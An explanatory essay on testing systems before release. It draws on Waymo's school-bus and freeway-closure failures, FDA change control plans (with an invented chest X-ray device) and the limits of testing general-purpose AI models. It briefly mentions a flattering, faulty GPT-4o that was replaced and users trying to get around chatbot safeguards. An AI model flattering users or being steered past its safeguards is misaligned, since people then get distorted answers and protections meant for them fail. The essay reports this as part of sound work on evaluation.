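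In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after the fix was supposed to be in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### What the scenarios missed

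Stopped school buses are an obvious thing to test, and Waymo's cars encounter thousands of them every week. The recall filing doesn't list the school-bus tests that the August release had passed. In December, NHTSA requested all of those tests and the number of stopped buses each car had encountered in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

The description of the fault suggests that a reasonable test could have missed it. Many of the cars stopped correctly but set off again too soon, so they would have passed a simulation that ended once they had stopped. The simulation has to keep the bus there, perhaps with vehicles queuing behind, for long enough that the car might move off to avoid blocking traffic. To catch the January failure, it also has to include a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer.

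Four positions for the bus, three states of its signals, five arrangements of other traffic, four kinds of light and three road layouts already produce 720 scenarios (4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3). Engineers call this rapid growth in combinations parameter explosion, and it forces them to choose which scenarios to test. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo was still working on one of these details in December, when it met the school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns.

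The failure was also rare. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week and passed two illegally, the failure rate would be one in 1,500. By the rule of three, testers would need about 4,500 independent encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that. The fleet would supply that many in a week and a half, but a simulator with a few hundred variations on the same scene would not.

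Adding a test for each known failure can still leave similar failures undetected. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled known closures. In May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. A test built from the Phoenix cases could easily have missed the Bay Area ones, because the cars there had to recognise cones instead of signs.

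Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). By November there had been more incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes on 19 November, this time before it had finished a fix.

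Waymo could take its cars off freeways while still running them elsewhere. Limiting a product's task in this way can also reduce what the company has to test.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

Makers of medical software often have to get permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a device, which discourages frequent retraining. In 2022 Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes listed in it without applying again.

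In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers to describe each planned change, explain how they will develop, test and release it, and assess its benefits and risks. The changes have to be specific enough to test, so a general plan to "improve the model" wouldn't qualify.

Take an invented device that examines chest X-rays of adults and flags a suspected collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at those images first. It works with two makes of X-ray machine. The plan might list these changes:

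| Planned change | Test | Acceptable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain on more X-rays to reduce false alarms | 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 700 without, none of them used in training | Finds at least 281 of the 300, with no more false alarms than the current version |
| Work with a third make of machine | The same numbers of X-rays, all from that make | Finds at least 281 of the 300, with no higher a false-alarm rate than on the other two makes |

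The maker chose 281 because it is the lowest result for which the 95% confidence interval stays above 90%. Radiologists can label the X-rays before retraining starts. When a new version is ready, the maker only has to run it on the saved images and count the correct answers.

Suppose the first retrained version finds 284 collapsed lungs and cuts false alarms from 70 to 45. The maker can release it under the plan. The next version raises only 20 false alarms but finds 279 collapsed lungs. Some hospitals might prefer it, but the plan doesn't allow the maker to release it. OpenAI accepted a comparable trade-off in October, when it gave free ChatGPT users a less flattering model that made more factual errors. A company has less room to make that kind of decision after seeing the results if a regulator has already approved a limit.

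Several changes would fall outside this plan:

- using the software on children, who weren't in the tests
- looking for lung cancer as well
- letting the software clear patients without a radiologist
- lowering the limit from 281 to 275

The last one changes the plan itself and would generally need a new review. The others change who the device is for or what doctors use it for, so they would need one too. Smaller changes that aren't in the plan fall under the FDA's ordinary rules, which may only require the maker to document them.

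The saved X-rays also become a less reliable test with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. A version that really finds only 90% of collapsed lungs has about a 2% chance of finding 281 or more of the 300. If the maker tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is roughly 30%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new X-rays after a while.

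### When tests can be built ahead

Both industries can build tests early because three conditions mostly hold. The task is limited, so the team can list what the system has to do. People already know many of the hazards from crash records or medical practice. The team can also measure the outcome. For example, it can check whether a car waited for the bus, and a scan can usually show whether a lung had collapsed.

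General-purpose models are furthest from meeting the first condition. GPT-6 Astra can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and customers can connect it to tools that OpenAI has never seen. A developer can't list all the uses of such a model, so it can't work through them one by one as the X-ray company can.

AISI can build tests for cyberattacks early because testers know what an attack looks like and a program can check whether the model captured the flag. It is much harder to prepare for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, or to agree on when a supportive answer becomes flattery. Users also deliberately try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, whereas few drivers or patients try to fool a car or an X-ray program.

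Waymo also has a practical advantage because it owns every affected car, knows which software each one runs and can review what happened on the road. AI developers have similar control over models on their own servers. OpenAI, for example, replaced the faulty GPT-4o in about a day. Developers don't have this control over a model whose files anyone can download.

The school-bus case shows the risk of relying too much on these conditions, which make it possible to write good tests in advance but don't ensure that anyone will think of the right ones. Waymo had a well-defined task, a familiar hazard and an outcome that a camera on the bus could record. It released software with the fault anyway, and it is still unclear whether the fix worked.

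### The case for narrow uses

One could object that hardly anyone uses a general-purpose model for everything. A hospital or software company usually wants it for one job and can write tests for that job, however broad the model is.

Zhou makes a similar proposal for an assistant that answers questions about how to use a clinical research platform. The assistant has a declared scope, so it should refuse or redirect requests for a diagnosis even if it could answer them correctly. Zhou counts an answer as wrong if it contradicts an authoritative source or leaves out something an expert would consider necessary. This makes the outcome measurable, because the company can collect questions and agreed answers before the next model comes out.

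Zhou would also test for leaks of private data, biased answers and attempts to manipulate the assistant. The tests cover the filters, the software that connects the model to the company's documents, and the application around them. Most of this can stay in place when the company changes models. The company could write its own change plan, under which version B may replace version A if it answers at least 95% of the saved questions correctly and refuses at least 99% of those outside its scope.

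This is a good answer for a company with a narrow product. But people can type anything into a text box, so the limits on the task depend partly on the filters, which the company has to retest with each new model. An agent that can send emails or run programs is harder to confine than an assistant that only quotes a manual.

It also leaves the model's developer with most of its own testing to do. The clinical company can show that its assistant refuses to give a diagnosis, but that doesn't show what another customer could do with the same model and no filters. The developer still has to test the model for dangerous abilities before it sells access to either customer.
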